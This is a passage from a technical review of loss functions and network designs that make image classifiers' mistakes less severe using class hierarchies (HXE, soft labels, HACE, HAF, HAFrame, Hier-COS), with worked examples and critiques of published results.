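A higher α makes the weights shrink faster. With α = 0.5, the weights are 0.607 for "animal or vehicle" and 0.368 for "which animal". Suppose the picture shows a dog, but the network gives "dog" a probability of only 0.2, one wrong class 0.7, and the other two 0.05 each.

| Class that gets 0.7 | p(animal) | Probability of "dog" among animals | Cross-entropy | HXE |
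|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.62 |
| Car | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.92 |

For "cat", the HXE is 0.607 × 0.105 + 0.368 × 1.504 = 0.62. Cross-entropy is the same in both cases, while HXE is about 50% higher when the network favours the vehicle.

The weights become very uneven in a deep tree. With α = 0.5, the first choice counts about 245 times as much as the twelfth, so learning to separate closely related classes reduces the loss very little. With α = 0.2, the first choice counts only nine times as much.

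### Soft labels from a tree

Ordinary cross-entropy compares the network's output with a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Soft labels give related classes some of this target. If i is the true class, the target for class j is:

yᵢⱼ = exp(−β dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−β dᵢₖ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the LCA height of the two classes divided by the height of the tree, so it runs from 0 to 1. The loss is −Σⱼ yᵢⱼ ln pⱼ, which is lowest when the output matches the target. A high β keeps nearly all of the target probability on the true class, and a low β spreads it over the other classes too.

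The spread can be wide when there are many classes. Suppose β = 5 and 600 other classes are at distance 1 from the true class. If the true class has a weight of 1, each of the others has a weight of exp(−5), or about 0.0067. Together the others have a weight of 4.04, so the true class gets only 1/5.04, or about 0.2, of the target.

Classes closer to the true class in the tree get larger targets. In a tree of height 13, a class whose lowest common ancestor (LCA) with the true class is at height 1 gets a target 68% as large as the true class's. These targets only weakly train the network to distinguish a beagle from a basset hound, even when the picture is clear.

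### What each loss teaches with unlimited data

Some differences between these losses would remain even if the network had unlimited training pictures and could learn any output. The derivation here starts from the formulas, not from a published analysis.

Let tᵢ be the true probability that a certain picture belongs to class i. With soft labels, the average target for class j over many such pictures is Σᵢ tᵢ yᵢⱼ. The loss is lowest when the network's output equals this average. Now define the cost of answering j when the true class is i as:

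Cᵢⱼ = yᵢᵢ − yᵢⱼ

The cost Cᵢⱼ of answering j when the true class is i is zero for a correct answer and grows with distance in the tree. The network's output for class j is then Σᵢ tᵢ yᵢᵢ − Σᵢ tᵢ Cᵢⱼ. Only the second sum depends on j, and it is the expected cost of answering j, so the class with the largest output has the lowest expected cost. However, the probability the network assigns to that class is no longer the chance that it is correct.

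HXE, by contrast, applies ordinary cross-entropy to the choice between branches at each fork in the tree. Sibling branches have the same weight because they are at the same depth, so the best output is the true probability of each branch, whatever the weight. Multiplying these probabilities along the path to a class gives the true probability of that class, so the network's top answer is the most probable class.

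The five-class tree from earlier sections shows the difference. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.40 for "bicycle", 0.30 for "beagle", 0.25 for "basset hound" and 0.05 for "cat". After unlimited training, the outputs would be:

| Class | Cross-entropy or HXE | Soft labels, β = 5 | Soft labels, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.400 | 0.334 | 0.217 |
| Beagle | 0.300 | 0.284 | 0.223 |
| Basset hound | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.218 |
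| Cat | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.165 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 0.066 | 0.177 |

The answer changes to "beagle" with β = 1, as it did under the minimum-expected-cost rule with LCA heights, but stays "bicycle" with β = 5. When β is high, every mistake has nearly the same cost, so the answer is usually the most probable class. When β is low and the total in the formula's denominator is similar for every class, the costs are close to proportional to LCA height.

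If those totals differ, soft labels can favour classes that have few relatives. Suppose β = 5, a dog breed has 100 other breeds at distance 0.2 and 500 classes at distance 1, and an isolated class has all 600 others at distance 1. The breed's soft label assigns about 0.024 to the breed itself, while the isolated class's label assigns 0.2 to that class. If a picture has an 80% chance of showing the breed and a 20% chance of showing the isolated class, the network's outputs for them are about 0.020 and 0.040. The network would then choose the less probable class, which could be a serious mistake. This happens because the formula unintentionally penalises mistakes on isolated classes more heavily.

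### Do the measured probabilities agree?

If the derivation is right, soft labels should ruin calibration and HXE should leave it mostly intact. Karthik and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of networks trained with both losses:

| Loss | tieredImageNet-H | tieredImageNet-H after temperature scaling | iNaturalist-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.61% | 1.61% | 4.32% |
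| HXE, α = 0.2 | 1.53% | 1.53% | 4.37% |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | 3.95% | 2.61% | 2.46% |
| HXE, α = 0.6 | 6.25% | 3.28% | 5.24% |
| Soft labels, β = 15 | 7.05% | 4.79% | 34.64% |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 58.99% | 10.92% | 24.53% |

These results agree well with the derivation. In Bertinetto and colleagues' tests on tieredImageNet-H, a soft-label network with β = 5 classified about 63% of images correctly. Its ECE of 59% means that it assigned an average probability of only about 4% to its top answer, as we would expect if most classes have close relatives that take a share of their target probability.

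Karthik and colleagues say that networks trained with either loss become steadily less well calibrated as the tree's influence grows. For HXE, their figures show this only on tieredImageNet-H, and the effect is small. On iNaturalist-19, two of the HXE networks in the table were calibrated about as well as the cross-entropy network, or better.

Temperature scaling can't fully correct the distortion from soft labels, because it divides all scores by one number and the distortion depends on each class's place in the tree. The derivation also suggests why the minimum-expected-cost rule made a soft-label network so much worse in the earlier test. The network's outputs already included the costs, and the rule applied them again. Soft labels are therefore a poor choice for anyone who plans to use that rule or whose costs may change.

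### How much accuracy the milder mistakes cost

Bertinetto and colleagues tested both losses on a ResNet-18 network that had already learned from ImageNet with ordinary labels. They trained it for another 200,000 steps with each loss. These are their results, with mistake severity in the third column of figures:

| Test set and loss | Error rate | AHD@1 | Mistake severity | AHD@5 | AHD@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
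| **tieredImageNet-H** | | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 31.58% | 2.20 | 6.97 | 5.63 | 7.05 |
| HXE, α = 0.2 | 32.31% | 2.22 | 6.87 | 5.53 | 6.89 |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | 37.24% | 2.45 | 6.58 | 5.44 | 6.14 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 31.72% | 2.21 | 6.98 | 5.62 | 7.04 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.29% | 2.47 | 6.62 | 5.19 | 6.26 |
| **iNaturalist-19** | | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 44.04% | 1.07 | 2.43 | 1.91 | 2.87 |
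| HXE, α = 0.1 | 44.01% | 1.03 | 2.33 | 1.79 | 2.70 |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | 52.06% | 1.13 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 2.30 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 44.00% | 1.03 | 2.35 | 1.58 | 2.29 |
| Soft labels, β = 10 | 55.54% | 1.16 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.99 |

The strong settings reduce average severity but increase total harm, measured by the height of mistakes in the tree. On tieredImageNet-H, HXE with α = 0.5 lowers average mistake severity from 6.97 to 6.58. But per 1,000 pictures, it makes about 57 more mistakes and raises the total height of all mistakes by about 250.

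With unlimited data, HXE would lose no accuracy, and soft labels should not make the total noticeably worse. The worse results in the table therefore probably come from limited training. Under HXE, the penalties for confusing close relatives are so small that the network may not have learned to separate them in 200,000 steps. Under soft labels, the targets for close relatives are so similar that a small error in the output can change the top answer.

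The mild settings look better. On iNaturalist-19, HXE with α = 0.1 and soft labels with β = 30 both match cross-entropy's accuracy and reduce AHD@1 by about 4%. Soft labels also reduce AHD@5 from 1.91 to 1.58, so they improve the ranking below the top answer without reducing accuracy. Results on tieredImageNet-H show little sign of a similar benefit.

Karthik and colleagues did not reproduce the gain in AHD@1. Skipping a step that shrank the pictures before training made all their networks more accurate. In their tests on iNaturalist-19, cross-entropy had a better AHD@1 than soft labels with β = 30.

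Another of their results makes this comparison less convincing. They tried β = 200, which leaves less than a billionth of the target for other classes, so the soft labels are practically the same as ordinary ones. That network should have matched the one trained with cross-entropy, but its accuracy was 58.77% instead of 59.62%, and its AHD@1 was 0.999 instead of 0.960. The difference must come from chance or from something else in the training. For AHD@1, it is larger than the difference between β = 30 (0.976) and cross-entropy. Compared with β = 200, β = 30 had slightly lower accuracy but a better AHD@1. The evidence is too weak to show whether mild soft labels improve the top answer, and finding out would take several independent training runs per loss.

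### Training on a shuffled tree

People may want a measure of severity that has nothing to do with how things look. Bertinetto and colleagues tested whether these losses work with any tree by randomly rearranging the trees, training the networks again, and measuring severity on the rearranged trees. The networks did much worse than with the real trees, on both the severity of mistakes and the ranking of the top 20 classes. The researchers concluded that a tree has to reflect visual similarity for this kind of training to work well, which may limit its use with measures of severity specific to an application.

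Karthik and colleagues drew a different lesson from their shuffled tree, described earlier, and argued for applying the costs after training. But when the costs come from a tree, the minimum-expected-cost rule mostly improves the lower ranks, so it can't do much about the most important mistakes either.

The two studies compare accuracy against different baselines, so their claims can both be true even though they seem to conflict. Bertinetto and colleagues found that, at several settings, networks trained on a random tree made fewer mistakes than networks trained on the real one. Karthik and colleagues warn that training on an unreliable tree leads to more mistakes than training with ordinary cross-entropy.

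Bertinetto and colleagues suspect that a realistic tree stops the network from using accidental patterns that raise accuracy. A simpler explanation may follow from the soft-label formula. A real tree gives similar targets to classes that look alike, which are already hard for the network to separate. A random tree usually puts such classes far apart, so their targets stay distinct. The classes it puts close together, such as a beagle and a fire engine, are easy to tell apart anyway.

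A random tree is also an extreme test. In the driving example, most of the cost comes from a few kinds of mistake, and the other costs could still follow a sensible tree. Neither study tested costs that depart from a sensible tree for only a few kinds of mistake.

### Hierarchy-aware cross-entropy

*When Labels Have Structure* (Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano, May 2026) describes a newer loss, hierarchy-aware cross-entropy (HACE), which aims mainly at higher accuracy. HACE gives the network an output for every category in the tree as well as for every class. A category's total probability is its own output plus the outputs of everything below it, so "animal" is always at least as probable as "dog".

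HACE also spreads the target upwards from the true class. A setting called the dilution, d, determines how much stays at the bottom. The true class gets d, its parent d(1 − d), the next category up d(1 − d)², and so on, with the remainder going to the top of the tree. With d = 0.6 and the four-class tree from before, "dog" gets 0.6, "animal" 0.24 and the top 0.16. The top always has a probability of 1, so it adds nothing to the loss:

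HACE = −0.6 ln p(dog) − 0.24 ln p(animal)

If "dog" has a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.99 when 0.7 wrongly goes to "cat" and 1.30 when it goes to "car". Chan and colleagues stress that the loss needs both changes. The extra outputs would not affect the loss if the categories had no targets. Without the added-up probabilities, "dog" and "animal" would compete for probability as if a picture could not show both.

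HACE is closely related to HXE. Since ln p(dog) = ln p(animal) + ln p(dog | animal), the example is equivalent to giving "animal or vehicle" a weight of 0.84 and "which animal" a weight of 0.60. HACE should therefore also recover the true probabilities from unlimited data if all the classes in the tree are at the same depth. But its weights never differ by more than a factor of 1/d, however deep the tree is, so it doesn't give fine distinctions too little weight, as HXE can.

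Chan and colleagues describe HXE's weights as shrinking towards the top of the tree, but the formula in the 2020 paper makes them largest there. If their code followed their description, the HXE results in their comparison come from a different loss.

They trained six network architectures from scratch on three collections of pictures: CIFAR-100, aircraft models and North American birds. HACE was more accurate than cross-entropy in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and the average gain was 4.66 percentage points. A single gain of 20 points raises this average, and the median gain is about 2.6 points. On the birds, they also compared HACE with other losses. Some versions use label smoothing, which spreads a small part of the target evenly over all classes and ignores the tree. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

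| Network | Cross-entropy | With label smoothing | Soft labels, β = 10 | HXE, α = 0.5 | HACE | HACE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.94 | 66.57 | 67.04 | 65.98 | 67.93 | 70.81 |
| ResNet-34 | 71.01 | 72.15 | 71.01 | 70.62 | 69.44 | 73.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.07 | 71.47 | 70.41 | 69.57 | 67.90 | 73.15 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30.35 | 40.33 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 50.74 | 59.49 |
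| ViT-B/16 | 27.44 | 23.14 | 15.64 | 17.72 | 29.16 | 17.53 |
| Swin-T | 41.51 | 47.27 | 48.00 | 44.29 | 44.01 | 47.10 |

Chan and colleagues say that label smoothing alone doesn't explain HACE's advantage, but cross-entropy with label smoothing beats plain HACE on three of the six networks. The table also contains signs of unstable training. ConvNeXt-T learned almost nothing with soft labels or HXE, and with cross-entropy, ResNet-50 did much worse than the smaller ResNet-34.

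The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, probably explains part of the gain too. Chan and colleagues tried HACE at learning rates up to five times the highest they tried for cross-entropy, because HACE puts less weight on the true class and they wanted the steps for that class to be similar in size. But a higher rate may have suited the task whichever loss was used.

This is clearest in a test that trained only a final layer on top of a fixed network, DINOv2. HACE reached 58.97% accuracy on the aircraft images and cross-entropy reached 53.91%, but HACE reached at most 52.71% at the standard learning rate, which cross-entropy used. Cross-entropy's accuracy rose from 36.33% at a fifth of the standard rate to 53.91% at the full rate, so it might well have improved further at a higher one. For networks trained from scratch on aircraft images, HACE still did better than cross-entropy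 at the same learning rate, but only by about 1.9 points on average across the architectures and dilutions.

HACE may raise accuracy, but it's unclear whether it makes the remaining mistakes milder. Chan and colleagues report top-1 and top-5 accuracy, but not mistake severity, AHD@k or calibration. Their closest measure of severity is how often a network picks the right aircraft family or manufacturer. With ResNet-50, HACE matched or beat cross-entropy on 59 of 70 families, with an average gain of 7.21 points. But its accuracy on exact aircraft models also rose by almost 11 points, and a network that gets the model right also gets the family right. Much of the family-level improvement would therefore have happened even if the remaining mistakes were no milder.

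### When a model is too simple for accurate probabilities

If a network's probabilities are right, no training loss can lead to decisions with a lower expected cost than those of the minimum-expected-cost rule. Training with costs can still help when the model is too simple to learn the right probabilities, as Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025) proved with a small example in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*.

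The model has to answer "yes" or "no" from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is always positive. The true probability of "yes" depends on the ratio x₁/x₂. If missing a "yes" costs five times as much as a false alarm, the best rule is to answer "yes" whenever its probability is at least 1/6. This works out as:

x₁ ≥ −0.80 x₂

A linear model, which multiplies each measurement by a number and adds the results, can express this rule exactly. But it can't express the true probabilities, because they depend on a ratio. Because the example is symmetric, training the model with cross-entropy gives x₂ a weight of zero. The user can then move the threshold for x₁, but it will be the same for every x₂, whereas the right threshold is −0.08 when x₂ is 0.1 and −0.80 when x₂ is 1.

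Finocchiaro and colleagues proved that no threshold can repair the model in this example when the two mistakes have different costs. They also proved that a family of losses called embeddings leads to the best decisions if the model can express those decisions and a technical condition holds. One such loss is the weighted hinge. It falls to zero once the score is far enough on the correct side, so training doesn't sacrifice good decisions for more accurate probabilities. Multiplying cross-entropy by the cost of each class is more common but lacks this guarantee, and the researchers constructed an example with only four possible inputs where it leads to a wrong decision.

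They then tested the losses on tables of data about loans, students' results and diabetes. The figures are average costs, so lower is better:

| Data and model | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, corrected afterwards | Weighted cross-entropy | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, linear | 0.756 | 0.626 | 0.573 | 0.572 |
| Loans, four-layer network | 0.747 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.608 |
| Students, linear | 0.639 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.584 |
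| Students, four-layer network | 0.622 | 0.589 | 0.677 | 0.574 |
| Diabetes, linear | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| Diabetes, four-layer network | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.657 | 0.652 |

On the loan data, correcting a linear model afterwards achieves about 70% of the embedding's improvement. Correcting the four-layer network achieves nearly all of it, as we would expect if a more flexible model learns better probabilities. The students' results show a similar but weaker pattern.

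The diabetes results don't fit this pattern. The four-layer network trained with cross-entropy had 84.2% accuracy in every run, and the correction changed nothing. The network may have been predicting the same class for everyone. If so, its training failed, and the comparison provides little evidence about the loss.

Finocchiaro and colleagues also used a weaker correction in these tests than they could have. They multiplied the class scores by random weights and kept the set that worked best on separate data. With two classes, this is a reasonable way to search for a threshold. With three classes, as in the students and diabetes tasks, it can't reproduce every decision that the minimum-expected-cost rule would make, so these results underestimate what correcting afterwards can do.

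In a further test with the loans, a model could pass a case to someone else at a cost of 0.5. The linear embedding model had an average cost of 0.492, compared with 0.682 for uncorrected cross-entropy. Passing every case to someone else would have an average cost of 0.5, so the embedding model did only slightly better than that.

None of these tests used pictures, and image networks are usually far more flexible than these models. The proof is most relevant to very small networks, such as those in cheap cameras. HXE would lead a flexible network to the ordinary answer, which suggests that it can make mistakes less severe only when something prevents the network from learning the true probabilities. It would then make the network concentrate on the broad distinctions.

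### When a network fits its training pictures perfectly

A very flexible network has the opposite problem. Adding costs to its loss may barely affect it, because it makes no mistakes on the training pictures. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton weighted the loss for one class up to 256 times as heavily as the loss for another. This had a clear effect early in training, but after enough training, most of the weighted networks behaved like unweighted ones.

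A simplified case with two classes shows why the effect of weighting fades during training. Suppose two training pictures, one from each class, lie on either side of the boundary between the classes. Weighting one of them by 256 puts it about ln 256, or 5.5, farther from the boundary than the other, measured in the network's scores. If the total distance between the pictures is 20, the boundary moves from the middle to 64% of the way from the weighted picture to the other. Once the network classifies both correctly, further training mostly makes the scores larger. When the distance has grown to 200, the boundary is only 51% of the way across, and the weight has almost no effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally analyzes this fading in networks that can separate their training data.

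Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which penalises large network parameters, restores some of the effect of importance weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not. A small project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect fades on CIFAR-10 images. It did not find that L2 regularization restored the effect when one class was much rarer than the other, so this remedy may be unreliable.

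Another option is to stop training early. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) uses a simplified model of a network to explain the effect of weights early in training. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which weights affect larger networks less than smaller ones. It also cites work by Kini and colleagues that avoids this problem with a loss that alters the scores themselves.

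HXE's effect should fade in the same way. If the network gives the true class a probability of 1, every choice leading to it in the tree also has a probability of 1, so the loss is zero whatever the weights are. The same holds for HACE without label smoothing. Soft labels, however, never set the target for a single class to 1, so the tree keeps its influence even if the network fits every training picture. HXE had a large effect in Bertinetto and colleagues' tests, but they used checkpoints from around the lowest loss on held-out pictures, which is a form of early stopping.

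Most of the work on fading uses one weight per class. In *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues (2022) instead tested penalties for particular pairs of classes. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until the training loss was below 0.001. For each of the 90 possible mistakes between ten classes, they then trained the network for ten more rounds with a penalty for that mistake alone. The penalised mistakes did not become less frequent on test pictures. This shows only that a penalty fails when added after the network has fitted its training pictures. It might work better from the start of training, when weights have more effect.

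To make the costs affect training again, Chen and colleagues created harder training pictures. Their program slightly changes the pixels of a correctly classified picture to make a costly wrong answer more probable. It stops when the network gives that answer or the changes reach a set limit. The network then trains on the altered picture with its correct label, and pictures made for costlier mistakes get more weight. This moves the decision boundary away from the class where mistakes are costly.

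On CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen costs, this reduced the average cost by 23%, while accuracy fell only from 95.70% to 95.54%. On MNIST, the average cost fell by 46%, and accuracy fell from 99.67% to 99.62%. A penalty in the loss reduced the average cost by about 8% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on MNIST.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on 13,955 pictures of pills in medicine bottles, with costs set by a pharmacist. The total cost on the test pictures halved, from 36 to 18, and accuracy rose slightly. But the original network made only three mistakes that the pharmacist considered critical, and the new training removed two of them. Those two corrections account for the whole reduction in cost, so a larger test could give quite a different result.

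They did not compare their method with the minimum-expected-cost rule, because they consider such networks' probabilities too overconfident for it. Temperature scaling might correct some of this, and scaling the probabilities and then applying the rule takes much less computation than generating new pictures and retraining. The rule would also have been a stronger baseline here than in the tests with tree costs, because the costs of confusing medicines are asymmetric.

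## Networks built around a class hierarchy

The earlier layers of most networks turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its feature vector, and the final layer holds a vector of equally many numbers for each class. The network scores each class by taking the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. For vectors of a given length, the score is highest when both point in the same direction. If the vectors for "beagle" and "basset hound" point in similar directions, a network that gets a beagle picture's features slightly wrong will probably label it "basset hound" rather than "fire engine". Several researchers have therefore arranged a network's internal space to match a class tree.

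Ordinary training does not aim to reflect a class hierarchy. *Inducing Neural Collapse to a Fixed Hierarchy-Aware Frame for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Liang and Davis, 2023) starts from an effect called neural collapse. After long training, the features of each class gather around that class's vector, and the class vectors spread out until all pairs are equally far apart. With four classes, they point to the corners of a tetrahedron. The confusion matrices of real networks show groups of related classes, so Liang and Davis go too far when they argue that such a network's mistakes are mainly random.

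### Early versions

Barz and Denzler (2018), in *Hierarchy-based Image Embeddings for Semantic Image Retrieval*, wanted to improve image search. Someone who searches with a picture of an orange should get other oranges first, then apples and pears, but not orange tulips. Barz and Denzler define the similarity of two classes as one minus the ratio of their LCA height to the height of the tree. They give each class a vector of length 1, chosen so that the dot product of any two vectors equals the similarity of their classes.

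In the four-class tree from the previous section, "dog" and "cat" are animals, and "car" and "bus" are vehicles. The similarity is 0.5 within each pair and 0 between an animal and a vehicle. The program places one class at a time:

- dog = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- cat = (0.5, 0.87, 0, 0)
- car = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- bus = (0, 0, 0.5, 0.87)

The first number for "cat" must be 0.5 to give the right dot product with "dog", and the second makes the vector's length 1. The network then learns to turn each picture into a vector close to its class's vector.

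This works less well for classification. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Garg, Sani and Anand, 2022) reports an error rate of 62.63% on iNaturalist-19, compared with 36.44% for cross-entropy. The average mistake was milder (1.99 against 2.39), but AHD@1 was much worse (1.24 against 0.87). One likely reason is that species in the same genus have a similarity of 6/7, which puts their vectors only 31° apart. The basic loss pulls each picture towards its own class without pushing it away from neighbouring classes. Barz and Denzler also describe a version that adds cross-entropy, which should separate close relatives better.

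YOLO-v2, an object detector from 2016, applies a separate softmax at each branch of the tree, one to "animal" and "vehicle", another to "dog" and "cat", and so on. It then multiplies the probabilities along each path. HXE also multiplies probabilities along each path, but derives them from a single softmax over all the classes. In Garg and colleagues' tests, YOLO-v2's classifier had a higher error rate and a worse AHD@1 than cross-entropy on all three data sets.

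One of those results looks wrong, though. On CIFAR-100, YOLO-v2 has a reported AHD@1 of 1.19 and a mistake severity of 3.72, far above cross-entropy's severity of 2.35. When all classes are at the same depth, AHD@1 equals the sum of the error rates at all levels, because a mistake of height 3 is wrong at exactly three levels. But the error rates that Garg and colleagues list for YOLO-v2 add up to only 0.79, which implies a severity of about 2.5.

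### One classifier for each level

Garg and colleagues' own method, Hierarchy Aware Features (HAF), gives the network a classifier for each level of the tree, all using the same feature vector. Applying cross-entropy at every level would train the network on broad categories, which Dongliang Chang and colleagues found in 2021 makes the detailed answers worse. They gave each level its own part of the feature vector, but this becomes difficult when the tree has many levels. HAF instead uses the true labels mainly at the finest level, where it applies cross-entropy, and adds three other losses.

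A consistency loss trains the classifiers to agree. Suppose the finest classifier gives "dog" 0.50, "cat" 0.30, "car" 0.15 and "bus" 0.05. Its "dog" and "cat" probabilities add up to 0.80 for "animal", which becomes the target for the classifier one level up. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two classifiers' probabilities at that level, which is 0.024 if the coarser classifier gives "animal" 0.60. This divergence measures how far each set of probabilities is from their average, so training moves both classifiers towards each other.

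A margin loss compares pictures from different broad categories and pushes the network's predictions for them apart until their divergence reaches 3. According to the paper's formula, the divergence can never exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), so this loss always applies. A geometric loss adds the class vectors for "dog" and "cat", for example, scales the sum to length 1, and penalises the angle between the result and the vector for "animal".

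After training, the finest classifier alone gives the answer. These are Garg and colleagues' results with and without the minimum-expected-cost rule:

| Test set and method | Error rate | Mistake severity | AHD@1 | AHD@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 22.27% | 2.35 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| HAF | 22.27% | 2.24 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Cross-entropy with rule | 22.23% | 2.31 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
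| HAF with rule | 22.31% | 2.23 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| **iNaturalist-19** | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 36.44% | 2.39 | 0.87 | 1.97 |
| HAF | 36.40% | 2.28 | 0.83 | 1.62 |
| Cross-entropy with rule | 36.51% | 2.33 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| HAF with rule | 36.48% | 2.25 | 0.82 | 1.29 |
| **tieredImageNet-H** | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 30.60% | 7.05 | 2.16 | 5.67 |
| HAF | 30.50% | 7.03 | 2.14 | 5.62 |
| Cross-entropy with rule | 30.67% | 6.99 | 2.14 | 4.95 |
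| HAF with rule | 30.63% | 6.97 | 2.14 | 4.95 |

On CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist-19, HAF lowered the total height of the mistakes by about 5% while making nearly the same number of them, so the mistakes were milder on average. On tieredImageNet-H, HAF made almost no difference. For the lower ranks, the rule alone did better than HAF alone on all three data sets.

On CIFAR-100, the geometric loss seems to matter most. Adding only the consistency loss to cross-entropy left the severity at 2.36. Adding the geometric loss as well reduced it to 2.24, close to the full method's 2.22 in that test. On iNaturalist-19, the three losses contributed more evenly to the gain.

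Liang and Davis later tested HAF and also found milder mistakes on CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist-19, at almost the same accuracy as cross-entropy. But HAF did much worse than cross-entropy on FGVC-Aircraft, which has pictures of 100 aircraft types arranged in a three-level tree. Accuracy fell from 79.18% to 73.23%, and AHD@1 rose from 0.44 to 0.66. Sani and Anand, two of HAF's three inventors, got nearly the same result when they repeated this test.

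### Choosing the angles before training

Liang and Davis's own method, HAFrame, goes back to class vectors that stay fixed during training, but it can put close relatives further apart. For classes i and j with LCA height dᵢⱼ in a tree of height H, the cosine of the angle between their vectors is:

Sᵢⱼ = (1 − s) exp(−γ dᵢⱼ / H) + s

A program searches for the lowest s between −1 and 1 at which the matrix S is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. This ensures that vectors with these angles exist. The program then calculates the class vectors from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of S.

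The user chooses γ. In the four-class tree with γ = 1, "dog" and "cat" are about 78° apart, and "dog" and "car" are about 105° apart. With γ = 3, these angles are about 99° and 114°, so closely related classes are easier to separate, but the angle between them is closer to the angle between distantly related classes. Barz and Denzler's formula gives 60° and 90° for the same pairs.

HAFrame trains with a mixture of cross-entropy and a second loss. If h is the picture's feature vector, wᵢ the vector for class i and w_y the vector for the true class, the second loss is:

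Σᵢ (cos(wᵢ, h) − cos(wᵢ, w_y))²

The features of a dog picture must therefore be at the right angle to every class's fixed vector, not only the one for "dog". HAFrame also needs a few extra layers before the final one, because ordinary features are mostly zero or positive, while the fixed vectors can have negative entries.

On iNaturalist-19, HAFrame reduced mistake severity from 2.22 to 2.04 and AHD@1 from 0.65 to 0.59, while accuracy rose from 70.68% to 70.89%. Most of this improvement depended on the second loss, since severity was 2.19 with the fixed vectors and cross-entropy alone. On CIFAR-100, severity without the second loss was 2.37, slightly worse than an ordinary network's 2.34. Placing related class vectors close together is therefore not enough to make mistakes in the top prediction less severe, because the network also has to learn features that match the arrangement.

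### Hier-COS: an axis for every category

Sani and Anand point out that HAFrame gives each class only one direction, so related classes may be hard to separate when there are many of them. Their method, Hier-COS (Hierarchical Composition of Orthogonal Subspaces), gives every class and category below the top of the tree its own axis, at right angles to all the others. The top has no axis because every picture belongs to it. The four-class tree needs six axes, and iNaturalist-19 needs 1,189 for its 1,010 species.

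Each class or category also has a subspace, which contains every point that one can reach by moving along certain axes. These are the axes of its ancestors, its own axis, and those of its descendants. To classify a picture, a program measures how far the picture's feature vector x is from each subspace. The squared distance is the sum of the squared values on the axes that the subspace lacks:

d² = Σ xₑ², with e running over every axis outside the subspace

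Suppose a picture has the values 2 on "animal", 1 on "vehicle", 1.5 on "dog", 0.5 on "cat", 2 on "car" and 0 on "bus":

| Class or category | Axes in its subspace | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Animal, dog | 5.25 |
| Cat | Animal, cat | 7.25 |
| Car | Vehicle, car | 6.50 |
| Bus | Vehicle, bus | 10.50 |
| Animal | Animal, dog, cat | 5.00 |
| Vehicle | Vehicle, car, bus | 6.50 |

The nearest class is "dog", even though the picture has a higher value on "car" than on "dog", because its value on "animal" is strong. At the broader level, the nearest class is "animal", so the two answers agree.

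Sani and Anand prove that the answers at all levels agree for an ideal picture, whose only nonzero values are on the axes of its class and that class's ancestors. Suppose a dog picture has 2 on "animal", 2.5 on "dog" and 0 elsewhere. The subspaces for "dog" and "animal" both contain these two axes, so the picture's distance to each is zero. The subspace for "vehicle" contains neither axis, so the distance is √(2² + 2.5²), or about 3.2. In any tree, the distance to the true ancestors is zero. Every other category at the same level lacks at least the axis of the class itself, so its distance is above zero.

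The distances also follow the tree. "Cat" lacks only the "dog" axis, so its distance is 2.5, while "car" and "bus" lack both axes and have a distance of 3.2.

Real pictures are not ideal, and their answers can disagree. If the first picture had 1 on "animal" and 1.5 on "cat", with the other values unchanged, the nearest class would be "car" but the nearest category would be "animal". Sani and Anand measured how often pictures were right at every level:

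| Test set | Right class | Right at every level |
|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 81.74% | 81.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.79% | 77.37% |
| iNaturalist-19 | 71.15% | 69.93% |

On iNaturalist-19, about 12 in 1,000 pictures were assigned the right species but a wrong broader category. These gaps are smaller than HAF's, but looking up the predicted class's broader categories in the hierarchy would remove them. With this lookup, an ordinary cross-entropy network would be right at every level for 77.77% of CIFAR-100 pictures, slightly more than Hier-COS.

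During training, the target gives more weight to the class than to its ancestors. In the four-class tree, a dog picture's target is 0.62 for "dog" and 0.38 for "animal". A second loss reduces the values on axes that don't belong to the picture's class or its ancestors. When Sani and Anand reversed the weights on CIFAR-100 to favour broad categories, average severity fell from 2.21 to 1.92, but accuracy fell from 77.79% to 51.08% and AHD@1 rose from 0.49 to 0.93.

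### Results on four data sets

Sani and Anand compared Hier-COS with cross-entropy and their own runs of HAFrame. The figures for the minimum-expected-cost rule come from Liang and Davis, who applied it to an ordinary cross-entropy network:

| Test set and method | Accuracy | Mistake severity | AHD@1 | AHD@5 | HOPS |
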